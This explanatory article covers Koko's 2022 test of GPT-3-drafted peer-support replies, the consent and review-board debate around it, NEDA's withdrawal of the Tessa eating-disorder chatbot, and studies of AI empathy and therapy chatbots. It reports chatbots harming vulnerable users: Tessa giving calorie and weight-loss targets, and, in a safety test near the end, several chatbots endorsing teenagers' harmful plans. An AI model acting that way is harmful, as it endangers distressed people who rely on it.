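# The Koko GPT-3 controversy and the debate over AI chatbots in mental health care

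## What Koko did and why it was criticised

Koko is a free, non-profit online service that offers peer support, which is help from people who are not clinicians but have often had mental health problems themselves. For a few days in October 2022, it let its volunteers answer distressed users with messages drafted by GPT-3. GPT-3, made by OpenAI, is a large language model (LLM), an AI system that writes text by predicting what comes next. Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, described the test on Twitter on 6 January 2023. More than 1,200 people replied, and most sided with the critics, according to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*. The critics' main complaint was that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without asking them. One sentence in Morris's thread also started a separate argument about whether sympathy from a machine can comfort anybody.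 Later writers on AI in mental health have cited the episode alongside the 2023 withdrawal of Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot.

### How the service worked

Koko dates from 2015, according to Graber-Stiehl (2023) in *Nature*. New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) reported that by early 2023 Koko claimed on its website to have more than 2 million users, most of them adolescents.

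People used Koko through messaging apps such as Discord and Telegram. In its welcome text on Discord, Koko promised "real people who truly get you". Reporters tried the Discord version for Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) and found it rather clunky. A bot asked users to choose a topic, such as dating, school, family or eating disorders, then to describe their problem and tag their "most negative thought". It sent the post to another user and, while they waited for a reply, gave them someone else's post to answer. It offered a few stock openings, such as "I've been there", and asked them to add some sentences of their own. Users were anonymous to each other.

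In this ordinary role, Koko Bot behaved much like a rule-based chatbot, which gives only answers that people have written in advance. Regular users knew it as the bot that asked the menu questions. Koko released the GPT-3 feature under the same name.

### The October 2022 test

Koko changed only how volunteers wrote their replies. Users still posted problems for volunteers to answer, but on Discord a volunteer could now write a reply alone or "With Koko", according to *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that draws on Morris's demonstration video. If the volunteer chose "With Koko", a version of GPT-3 tuned to respond positively to mental health posts drafted a full reply in seconds. The volunteer could send the draft unchanged, edit it or discard it. If the volunteer sent it, the recipient also saw the note "written in collaboration with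 Koko Bot".

Some of the angrier reactions missed that people in distress did not chat with GPT-3 directly. But the volunteers who used it to reply to them had no training. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, said in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* that peer support can work very well when the helpers are suitably trained, and that Koko's were not. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked in Vice who would be responsible for a harmful suggestion, and whether Koko was leaving that responsibility to the volunteers who chose to use the system.

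In his thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*, Morris wrote that Koko had used the method "on about 30,000 messages". He reported that recipients rated messages composed by AI under human supervision significantly higher than those written by humans alone (p < .001), and that response times fell by 50%, "to well under a minute". Koko then withdrew the feature "pretty quickly".

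Koko published no study, so outsiders can conclude very little from these numbers. Even the count is uncertain. Gizmodo took 30,000 to be the number of AI-assisted messages sent, but *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* says Koko offered AI assistance on 30,000 posts and volunteers accepted it about half the time, which would put the number of messages nearer 15,000.

The p-value means that if recipients liked both kinds of message equally, chance would produce a gap as large as Koko's less than once in a thousand tries. It does not show that the gap was large, because with thousands of ratings even a gap too small to matter can produce a p-value that low. Morris did not give the size of the gap, the rating scale or the number of recipients who left a rating. The volunteers also chose when to use GPT-3. They may have clicked "With Koko" on the easier posts, or the keener volunteers may have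 clicked it more, and either habit could raise the scores even if the drafts did not help. The psychologist Grohol (2023), in *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*, pointed out that Morris never said how many drafts the volunteers had edited substantially. Grohol also doubted that Koko had measured harm at all. A high rating shows that someone liked a message when it arrived, but it does not show that the message helped.

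The claim of faster responses is the easiest to believe, since generating a draft in seconds is quicker than typing a reply. But that speed also weakens the case for human review as a safeguard, because well under a minute leaves little time to read a stranger's account of distress, read the draft and decide whether it is a suitable reply.

### The disputed sentence

After reporting the good numbers, Morris explained that Koko had dropped the feature because it stopped working once "people learned the messages were co-created by a machine". He added in the thread that simulated empathy "feels weird, empty".

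Most readers took "people" to mean Koko's users. On that reading, users had liked the messages without knowing that an AI had helped write them, and felt cheated when they found out. In *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, an article for the technology site Ars Technica, Edwards wrote that people rated the responses highly until they learned where they came from. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* also states that users' ratings dropped after the discovery. Morris had reported no such drop, and the only comparison of ratings in his thread favours the AI-assisted messages.

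Over the following days, Morris explained what he had meant. On 7 January he tweeted that Koko had not been pairing people with GPT-3 without their knowledge, that the feature was "opt-in" and that "everyone knew" about it while it was live. He told Vice that users had known from the start because of the note and their introduction to the service. He said the change, "at least to me", was that over time one could start to spot the messages that volunteers had barely edited. He told Gizmodo explicitly that "people" meant himself and his team.

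This explanation fits awkwardly with the word "learned", because the team had built the feature and already knew where the messages came from. In its favour, Morris's sentence gives no figures, unlike the two claims just before it, and the rest of the thread is a general reflection on e-cards, effort and loneliness. The sentence reads like Morris describing his own reaction. If so, the most quoted line of the affair records the impression of a few staff members and is not evidence of how 4,000 users felt. If Morris's first wording was accurate, there is still no published data to support it.

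### Whether the note amounted to consent

Even if every recipient saw the note, it would have provided only disclosure, which here means telling people that AI wrote, or helped to write, what they are reading. Informed consent requires people to agree after learning what the researchers will do and what the risks are, but the note arrived with the message, when the recipient was already in the test.

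It was also a poor disclosure. Grohol called it cryptic, and the bot's history supports that description. A regular user would have known Koko Bot as the program with the menus and could easily have assumed that it had offered the volunteer a stock opening, as it always did. Graber-Stiehl reported that even the volunteers did not know GPT-3 had written the drafts, which reached them under the line "I'm just a robot, but here's an idea of how I might respond". This report is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone knew about the feature, unless the claim means only that people knew the bot had started saying more.

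Arthur Caplan, who founded the medical ethics division at New York University's Grossman School of Medicine, was careful about the facts and severe about the principle. He found it "somewhat murky" whether users knew, in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, and said that if they did not, the test was "highly unethical". People with mental health problems need clear consent, in his view, including a warning that the tool is experimental. Torous argued along similar lines. Anyone who uses technology outside the standard of care should "overly disclose" it, he told Gizmodo, because people who seek this kind of help are in a vulnerable state. (Caplan and several headlines spoke of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released only at the end of November 2022, after the test.)

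In reply, Morris told the news site Insider that all users must give consent to use the service and that the test involved "no deception" and "no further risk", Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Furor over use of ChatGPT in mental healthcare* (2023) reported. In Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023), he compared the drafts to the starter messages that social networks offer for wishing a friend happy birthday. The mechanisms are comparable, but the stakes are less so, and people who agree to use a service that promises "real people" are not obviously agreeing to the use of an LLM. Morris said new users went through an introduction, which might settle whether they had agreed to this, but he quoted only the note in his replies.

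### Whether users could opt out

Morris called the feature "opt-in", which was true for the volunteers, who had to choose "With Koko" before GPT-3 wrote anything, but not for the recipients. Grohol objected that recipients "had no real way of opting out". Morris came close to conceding this when he told Vice that the message carried a note and that users "could decide to read or not".

A user who had just confided a dark thought to a stranger could decline to read the reply only by going without the help they had asked for. Morris mentions no setting in his explanations that would have let users request only human-written replies. Koko could presumably have added one easily, since the service already opened with multiple-choice questions. This was perhaps the simplest of the complaints, and it drew the least attention.

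### Whether a review board should have seen it

Koko's test did not go before an institutional review board (IRB), a US committee that reviews research on people before it begins. Caplan thought the test should have had close review before, during and after. An IRB can approve a study, demand changes or reject it. It has at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no tie to the institution. These requirements come from the Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with human subjects, which the US Department of Health and Human Services reproduces in its *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018).

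Many critics went further and assumed that Koko had broken the law. Gizmodo at first stated that experiments on people without informed consent are illegal, then issued a correction noting that IRBs sometimes grant exceptions. Edwards published a more important correction, which said that the regulation he had cited applies only to federal research projects. More exactly, it applies to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, if that department has adopted the rule. For other studies "there is not a comprehensive set of regulations", according to HHS's *Lesson 1*, a training course for researchers. Many universities apply the Common Rule to all their research as a matter of policy, which may be why academics so readily mistook it for a general law. The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules that bind private companies when they test drugs or medical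 devices, but neither Caplan nor Grohol argued that a drafting aid for volunteers was either.

The federal research rules did not plainly bind a private non-profit using its own money, and reports of Koko's test mention no federal funding. State law makes it risky to conclude that no research rules applied. *Perspectives on choice of law challenges in multistate precision medicine research* (2022), by the Georgia State University law professor Leslie Wolf, Beskow and colleagues, explains that federal law sets only a minimum and that many states have their own laws that may apply to research. People in the same multi-state study can therefore have different rights. *Equal Rights and Protections in Human Subjects Research*, by Wolf and Beskow, calls on Congress to end these differences. Neither work is about Koko, but a service on Discord can draw users from any state, so the laws of several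 states could be relevant.

Morris also offered two different defences to Insider. He said that the test was "just a product feature explored" and that it would have been "exempt" had it been a university study.

Under the Common Rule, research means a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A company that tests a feature to see whether its customers like it can reasonably say that it is not doing research. That was harder for Morris to say because he called the test an experiment, reported a significance level and drew general conclusions about machine empathy. Edwards reported that Morris also argued the test would be exempt because he had no plan to publish the results. But publication is not part of the definition of research or the conditions for exemption, and Morris had arguably published the results in a Twitter thread.

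Under the rule, "exempt" describes research on people that falls into one of eight listed categories, mostly low in risk, and is therefore excused from most of the rule's requirements. The category closest to Koko's test covers "benign behavioral interventions", and its official examples include online games and puzzles. Morris stressed that Koko collected no names, email addresses or phone numbers, and anonymity does satisfy one of the conditions. But this exemption covers only adults, and by Koko's own account most of its users were adolescents. The intervention must also be brief and harmless, and the subject must agree to it beforehand.

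In HHS's *Attachment B* (2017), a federal advisory committee concluded that only a "knowing participant" can count as having agreed, but it set the bar fairly low. People who know that researchers will collect data while they do a computer task may have agreed by continuing. One plain sentence before a user posted might therefore have met the agreement requirement, though the age limit would still have applied. Morris also said that earlier, more complex Koko research had been exempt. That may well be true, but the exemption would not extend to a new intervention with different users.

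So the charge of illegality was weak, and Morris's claim to a university-style exemption was not much stronger. He made some concessions about what Koko should have done. He told Gizmodo that whether such work outside universities should go through an IRB was "an important question", and he wrote on Koko's site that its clinical advisory board would meet to discuss IRB approval for future work. Grohol replied that Koko was consulting the board months too late.

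## How Koko and the Tessa withdrawal became warning cases

Later writers have mostly cited Koko as a warning about consent, though a few have cited it as evidence that AI improves peer support. Several of these writers get the facts slightly wrong. Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot withdrawn in 2023, is much better documented, because people who tried it saved screenshots of its dieting advice and the charity that offered it accepted that such advice could do harm.

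### What writers have cited Koko for

Baxter, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Public Versus Academic Discourse on ChatGPT in Health Care*, sorted tweets about ChatGPT and health into eight topics. Mental health was the only topic on which most tweets were negative (about 52% of 387, after neutral tweets were excluded). The researchers give Koko as an example of doubtful consent. Koko used GPT-3, but they searched only for tweets containing the word "ChatGPT", so they found tweets about Koko only if the writer confused the two models or mentioned both. The search covered December 2022 to March 2023, which includes the weeks when people were arguing about Morris's thread. Some of the negative tweets were probably about Koko, so the 52% figure is weak evidence of wider public distrust.

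The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, has the harshest wording. Its entry is titled *Startup Misled Research Participants about GPT-3 Use in Mental Healthcare Support*, which states as fact the point that Morris disputed. The entry lists research participants and Koko's customers as allegedly harmed, but the only wrongs it describes are deception and the lack of ethical review. It also dates the incident to December 2022, about two months after it happened.

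At least one research team cited what is evidently the Koko case as a reason to change its methods. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) compares LLMs with human peer counsellors over whole sessions, a question for which a live experiment "would seem necessary". The researchers decided against one, citing criticism of an unnamed digital mental health company for using LLMs in peer support without explicitly informing users. Instead, they took public transcripts of real peer counselling and generated matching sessions with an LLM. That was a cautious choice, but the Koko case only partly supports it, because critics objected mainly to the missing consent and review, and a university team could have arranged both.

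*Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (Lee, Suh and colleagues, 2024) instead cites the episode favourably. It uses Gizmodo's report to support the statement that, in "non-peer-reviewed studies", LLM support made peer-support messages faster and better. Both claims come from Morris's thread, and "non-peer-reviewed" is a generous description because Koko never wrote up the results. The paper discusses the risk that machine empathy deceives people, but cites other works for it. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* also mentions Koko favourably, as the kind of peer-support service that empathetic chatbots could help.

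Few works from 2025 seem to mention Koko, and works from 2026 are even harder to find. Besides Baxter and colleagues, Psychiatric Times (2025) listed Koko among 30 "chatbots" that its writers had reviewed for harms. Koko, a network of human volunteers, appears there alongside products such as ChatGPT and Character.AI, and inclusion does not mean the writers found any harm.

### The Stanford brief and the paper behind it

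Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*, cite one Fast Company article about Koko and ChatGPT for several different statements. They cite it when they write that companies have used LLMs to help peer counsellors express more empathy, which is a fair description of Koko. They cite it again when they write that startups have faced criticism for using generative AI without disclosing it to users. The article, which also appeared as Fast Company Middle East's *People are using AI for therapy*, does report the criticism. But it adds that Koko's users knew the bot was helping to write the messages, so it is a poor source for the claim that nobody told them. (Morris also supplied a detail there that his thread had left out: recipients could rate each reply "good", "okay" or "bad".)

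Stade and colleagues also cite the article when they say that consumers are "already attempting to use LLMs for quasi-therapeutic purposes". The article supports this well, since it describes Reddit users sharing ways to make ChatGPT give therapeutic answers.

In June 2024 Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published a policy brief based on *Toward Responsible Development and Evaluation of LLMs in Psychotherapy* (2024), by Stade, Stirman and colleagues. The brief's statement is stronger than the paper's: consumers are "already conversing with LLM-powered therapy chatbots". Of the four links on the brief's first page, three lead to GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, which the opening sentence names, and the fourth leads to the Fast Company article. The brief most likely cites the article for the statement about consumers, since the paper cites it for the milder version.

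If so, the brief misdescribes Koko. A therapy chatbot is one that a company builds or markets to treat or relieve mental health problems, and that people talk to directly. Koko's users wrote to volunteers, not to GPT-3. The Reddit users in the article did talk directly to an LLM, but they used ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot not built for mental health. The statement itself was true by 2024. The paper names a suitable example in Youper, a commercial mental health chatbot that mixes pre-written and generated replies.

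This matters because Stade and colleagues classify systems by how much a human oversees them. In their scheme, borrowed from self-driving cars, an "assistive" system does small tasks for a therapist, a "collaborative" one drafts material for the therapist to check, and a "fully autonomous" one treats the patient without direct oversight. Koko's test was close to the collaborative kind, with an untrained volunteer in the therapist's place. Stade and colleagues warn that busy therapists may fail to check a collaborative system's drafts. Koko's test had a similar weakness, which a reader who takes Koko for an autonomous therapy chatbot will miss.

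### How Tessa was built and tested

Tessa began as a university research project, and an institutional review board at Palo Alto University approved the study of its design. The researchers already had an online program, Student Bodies, that aimed to prevent eating disorders in at-risk women. It worked better when a human moderator encouraged the users, but hiring enough moderators to reach large numbers of people cost too much. With funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit, the team turned the program into eight automated conversations on subjects such as exercise, bingeing and images in the media. X2AI, the company later known as Cass, supplied the chatbot.

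*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) explains why the team chose a rule-based design. A rule-based chatbot picks from pre-written replies, for example by matching keywords in the user's message. A reviewer can read every reply beforehand, and the main danger is that the software sends an otherwise harmless reply at the wrong moment. A generative chatbot composes new replies from patterns in the text it was trained on. It can respond to remarks that nobody foresaw, but reviewers can't read all its possible replies beforehand.

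At first, Tessa's stored replies sometimes praised harmful answers. Asked when she had felt best about her body, one user said it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. The chatbot congratulated her on recognising a moment of confidence. Over six months, seven reviewers read more than 150,000 messages to and from the chatbot to find such failures, which took no more than about 60 hours in total. They replaced much of the praise with neutral wording. They also used an AI component that classified each user's message as positive, negative or unclear, so that the chatbot could send a reply written for that category.

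Tessa's AI component chose between human-written texts and wrote none of its own. In *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, Sharp, Torous and West (2023), of whom Torous had also criticised Koko, argue that this component meant Tessa was never truly rule-based, and they cite its inappropriate replies as evidence. This seems mistaken, because people had written those replies in advance and the AI component was part of the remedy. Sharp and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that nobody can assume a chatbot's trial results will still hold after a software upgrade.

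*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports a fairly encouraging trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape fell further in the chatbot group, but the difference was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation at both three and six months. The chatbot made no difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women had adopted thinness as an ideal. At six months, though, the odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high in the chatbot group (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, since the women on it received nothing. Sharp and colleagues recommend comparing such programs with a chatbot that gives unrelated advice.

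### The helpline, the upgrade and the withdrawal

NEDA launched Tessa in February 2022, while it still ran a helpline staffed by people. On 31 March 2023 its chief executive, Liz Thompson, told helpline volunteers that the service would close and that NEDA would "begin to pivot" to AI-assisted technology, naming Tessa. The public learned of this on 24 May, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). In a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, former helpline workers called the closure blatantly anti-union. Thompson gave other reasons, according to another report in the database: more people were calling, some of them in crisis, than the staff were equipped to handle, and callers waited nearly seven days on average for information.

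Tessa was a strange substitute for a helpline, since Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who helped lead its design, said it was not an open-ended tool that could offer "a listening ear". On 7 June Thompson said that the decisions about the helpline and Tessa had been separate and that people "may have" conflated them, but her email in March had linked the two.

By then Tessa was also no longer the program the researchers had tested. Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, said the company had added an "enhanced question and answer feature" during a systems upgrade in 2022. The feature used generative AI, so the chatbot could write its own answers.

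In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the eating disorder field who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It began with "healthy eating habits" but soon gave her a weekly weight-loss target, a daily calorie limit and a recommended calorie deficit. Maxwell posted about the exchange on social media. NEDA dismissed her complaint, then deleted its statement when evidence appeared, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent screenshots.

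NEDA and Cass disagreed about who was responsible. Thompson said that Cass had never told NEDA about the changes and that NEDA would not have approved them. Rauws said the changes were part of NEDA's contract. Neither organization published the contract, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

NEDA had been warned in October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder organisation, sent in screenshots of Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks such as fruit over "unhealthy" ones such as a bag of chips. NEDA passed them on, and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws told Michigan Public that this text was pre-scripted and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that the research team had written it. If Rauws was right, somebody had put unsuitable advice into Tessa's scripts, and the safety of a rule-based chatbot depends on the people who can edit its scripts.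 Rauws also mentioned a separate incident in early 2023, when the generative feature gave an answer outside NEDA's guidelines. He said that NEDA had reported it to Cass, but Thompson did not know which incident he meant.

### Koko and Tessa compared

| | Koko's GPT-3 test | Tessa after the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the message | GPT-3 drafted it, and a volunteer could edit it | People wrote the scripted replies, and a generative model wrote others |
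| Who checked it before it went out | An untrained volunteer | Nobody checked the generated answers individually |
| What users were told | A note credited "Koko Bot" as a collaborator | The chatbot's messages identified it as an AI |
| Documented harmful content | None made public | Screenshots from Maxwell and Ostroff |

Tessa was better than Koko on disclosure. *Does AI know you better than you know yourself?* (Kleeman, 2023) quotes its message to Maxwell: "I'm an AI chatbot here to support you." But Maxwell still could not tell whether an expert had written the next answer or a model had just composed it. By its own account, NEDA did not know either. Disclosure addresses the complaint that users were deceived, but it does very little to make bad advice less likely.

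A human check might have done more, since almost any volunteer who knew something about eating disorders would have stopped the advice Maxwell received. Even reviewing transcripts afterwards could have helped, as the researchers' 60 hours of reading had shown, but neither Thompson nor Rauws described a comparable review after the upgrade. Koko did have volunteers in place before each message went out, though nobody outside the organization knows how many bad drafts they stopped or let through.

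One case can disprove a claim that something never happens, but it cannot show how often it happens. Fitzsimmons-Craft said the original Tessa "couldn't go off the rails", but the version NEDA was offering in May 2023 plainly could. Nobody has published the number of conversations Tessa held after the upgrade or the share that included dieting advice. Maxwell's screenshots showed content that specialists, including NEDA's chief executive, considered dangerous for people with eating disorders. That was reason enough to withdraw the chatbot, although the screenshots did not show that a user relapsed. Koko's case is weaker evidence about safety in either direction because no data from it have been published.

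### Whether visible harm made Tessa the preferred example

News coverage is consistent with the idea that visible harm made Tessa easier to cite than Koko. The AI Incident Database lists 46 reports on Tessa, including *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023), and four on Koko. KQED used Tessa as its warning in an article on AI therapy. National Geographic cited Tessa as an example of harm and quoted Koko's co-founder, Morris, as an expert on where AI could be useful.

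But Tessa was also newsworthy for other reasons. A well-known charity was closing a helpline after more than 20 years, former staff were accusing it of attacking their union, and the replacement failed within a week of the news. Tessa might have attracted more reports than Koko even if its advice had been useless rather than harmful. The 46 reports also reflect what journalists wrote and the database's editors collected, not how often researchers later relied on the case.

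Researchers seem to choose between the cases according to their argument. *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 commentary on AI and eating disorders, cites the 2023 suspension, without naming Tessa, to show that flaws can appear even after a randomised trial. Koko could not support that point because it had no trial. Some specialists kept building rule-based chatbots. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of one for people awaiting eating disorder treatment. Ten months after the withdrawal, Stade and colleagues still listed Tessa as a rule-based chatbot that did not use LLMs, and they cited the article about Koko when discussing disclosure. Tessa is not much use in an argument about consent because its users knew they were talking to a machine.

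## What experiments and lawsuits show about therapy and companion chatbots

Morris claimed in his Twitter thread that people rate AI-assisted support highly but stop valuing it once they know AI was involved. Experiments support weaker versions of both claims. They provide less evidence on whether chatbots help people get better or keep them safe, and the most serious allegations of harm come from lawsuits.

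### Whether knowing about the AI spoils the message

Koko had studied this question years before the GPT-3 test. *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* (Morris, Kouddous and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests on the service. In the first, which drew on 37,169 people who joined in 2016, a bot answered some posts by reusing replies that volunteers had once written to similar posts. Users rated 79% of the bot's replies "ok" or "good", but they preferred new replies from peers. That preference could simply reflect quality, since some recycled replies fitted badly, including one that got the user's gender wrong.

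The second test, in January 2018, examined the effect of the label alone. Koko randomly divided 1,284 new users into two groups and sent everyone a first reply written by a peer, but told a third of them that it came from a bot. Of that group, 51.6% still rated the reply "good", compared with 60.6% of those who knew a peer had written it. The researchers did not check whether users believed the label. The bot also introduced itself with "I'm just a robot and I'm still learning", a line very similar to the one volunteers saw above GPT-3's drafts in 2022, and this alone may have lowered the ratings. The paper also suggests that people value the effort behind a kind message, a long-held view that Morris repeated in his 2023 remark about simulated empathy.

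Later experiments with LLMs mostly find a similar penalty for replies labelled as AI. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and read an AI-written reply, which the researchers said came from either an AI or a human. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them.

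The researchers also found that people rated supposedly human replies lower when they suspected that AI had helped, which is close to Koko's situation. But the researchers did not assign those suspicions at random, so a disappointing reply may have caused the suspicion. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of the nine studies with 272 people and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The label penalty was 0.47 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.34 in the original, though both groups rated the replies above 8 out of 10 on average. Zhao found no significant effect of suspecting AI help, but the sample was probably too small to rule one out.

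Some experiments find that people rate messages almost as highly when told an AI wrote them. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) showed 641 people relationship advice written by humans and by GPT-4, with the author labeled correctly, incorrectly or not at all. Readers preferred GPT-4's advice whatever the label, and the AI label lowered ratings only slightly, which did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. However, these readers were judging advice meant for somebody else, and who wrote a message may matter more to people seeking help with their own problems.

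In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues had 492 people get to know a partner online. In emotional conversations, the AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers had labelled it as human. The AI seems to have created this closeness by disclosing more about itself, although an LLM has to make up such personal details.

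In most of these studies, the researchers decided who got which kind of support, whereas people outside a laboratory usually have some choice. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between replies truthfully labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". Participants chose human replies more often, but gave higher ratings to the AI replies they chose. A weakness of this result is that the people who rated AI replies had just chosen to read them.

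Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, dealt with that weakness by separating what people wanted from what they got. In two of their experiments, people said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a human stranger or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text chat and told them which it was. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Among the 944 people in the final analysis, those who preferred an AI and got one gave the highest ratings. Those who preferred a human rated the AI and the human strangers about the same, though they were somewhat more satisfied with the AI. In an automated check, the AI was equally empathic towards both groups, so the difference probably came from people's preferences.

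Koko promised "real people", so its users had in effect asked for a human. If the result applies to them, AI drafts would have had little advantage among users who understood the note. The higher ratings Morris reported would then be easier to explain if many users had missed or misread the note. This is speculative, because no one in Shi and colleagues' experiments received a message written jointly by a human and an AI.

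### Whether AI helps peer supporters

The best trial of AI assistance in peer support took place before Koko's test. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested HAILEY, a program that suggests sentences a supporter can add to a reply or use to replace existing ones. The researchers recruited 300 supporters from TalkLife, a large peer-support platform, and asked each to answer ten old posts. They gave 139 of the supporters, chosen at random, access to HAILEY.

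Other TalkLife users then compared the replies and found the AI-assisted one more empathic 47% of the time, the unassisted one more empathic 37% of the time, and the two equal the rest of the time. An automatic empathy score rose from 1.48 to 1.77 out of 6, a 19.6% increase. Supporters who said they found it hard to write replies gained more, from 1.25 to 1.74.

So Morris's claim that AI can improve volunteers' messages is plausible, though the gain in HAILEY's trial was modest and both groups scored low. The trial also measured only how empathic the replies sounded to other readers. Nobody in distress received them, so the trial cannot show whether they would comfort anyone.

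The researchers kept the whole HAILEY trial off the live platform, which was a limit but also a protection. Supporters saw a consent form before they began. The researchers filtered out posts about suicide and self-harm and gave supporters a button to flag anything unsafe, but one post got through the filter because its author had put spaces between the letters of a self-harm term.

The University of Washington's review board judged the HAILEY trial exempt. That gives only limited support to Morris's claim that a university version of Koko's test would have been exempt too, because HAILEY's participants were helpers who had agreed to take part, while Koko's test also involved the people asking for help. Fewer than 3% of the supporters the researchers classified always consulted HAILEY and used its suggestions. This low figure doesn't apply to Koko, because HAILEY proposed changes to the supporter's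 own reply and Koko's volunteers got complete drafts from GPT-3.

*Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025) examined whether supporters can judge the replies they send. Twelve trained peer supporters chatted with a distressed "client" played by GPT-4o while an LLM suggested replies. Six mental health professionals then reviewed recordings of the chats. They praised the warmth of some supporters but often found that supporters gave advice too early or missed signs of distress. One supporter moved towards solutions without exploring the client's remark about wanting to "escape from all these".

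One supporter's messages seemed so scripted that a professional wondered whether a human had written them, yet the same professional thought this supporter had ignored better suggestions from the LLM. A robotic tone was therefore not good evidence of copying, which is a reason for some caution about Morris's statement that he could spot messages volunteers had barely edited. Supporters even used the suggestions more in sessions that the professionals rated as natural (about 30%, against 8% in the others), although with twelve sessions this may be chance. The study is too small to give error rates, and its client was unusually cooperative. But if trained supporters miss things in a calm laboratory chat, review by Koko's untrained volunteers seems a weak safeguard.

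### Whether therapy chatbots help

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot built for treatment. In March 2025, Heinz and colleagues published a randomised trial in the journal NEJM AI of Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. They assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Symptoms fell much more in the Therabot group, with a difference of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations for depression and anxiety. Participants in that group used the chatbot for more than six hours on average.

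This is a much larger effect than the Tessa trial found, but both trials compared the chatbot with a waiting list, which is a weak comparison. Therabot's staff also monitored the conversations and could step in. The trial therefore tested a specialised chatbot under supervision, and its result may not apply to ChatGPT or to a companion app that someone uses alone.

*Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, August 2026), a review of 66 studies of general-purpose LLMs, does not fill that gap. It excludes specially trained therapy chatbots and self-help outside clinical care, and its meta-analysis concerns diagnosis and screening. The meta-analysis pools eight studies of how well GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 detected conditions such as depression and suicide risk. GPT-4 detected an estimated 83% of cases, but the 95% confidence interval, 38%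 to 97%, is too wide for the estimate to be of much use to a clinic.

Only ten of the 66 studies concerned treatment support, and only four of those involved live use. Participants generally liked the chatbots, and in one study most adults with anxiety disorders felt GPT-3.5 had understood their anxiety. In simulated sessions, though, human therapists outperformed GPT-3.5 at cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on thoughts and habits. Leung and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too uncertain to support routine unsupervised use.

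Not all newer studies have a control group. Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, had 100 employees of a technology company work through a stressful situation with GPT-4o in one session. Their stress fell by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. Without a control group, the researchers cannot tell whether the chatbot caused the drop or whether writing about the problem for a few minutes would have worked as well. Participants had mixed feelings about the chatbot's expressions of empathy.

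### Safety tests

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) played three fictional teenagers in conversations with ten chatbots. Each teenager asked each chatbot to support two bad ideas, such as dropping out of school during a manic episode or dating a 24-year-old teacher. By Clark's count, the chatbots explicitly supported the idea in 19 of 60 cases, although the paper's tables add up to 20.

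According to those tables, ChatGPT, Gemini, Life Coach Robin, Abby, Talkie and Shane (a role-play therapist on Character.AI) each supported one idea. Replika, Earkick's Panda and Psychologist by Blazeman (another Character.AI therapist) each supported three, and Nomi supported five. Replika and Nomi are companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or other character in a lasting relationship.

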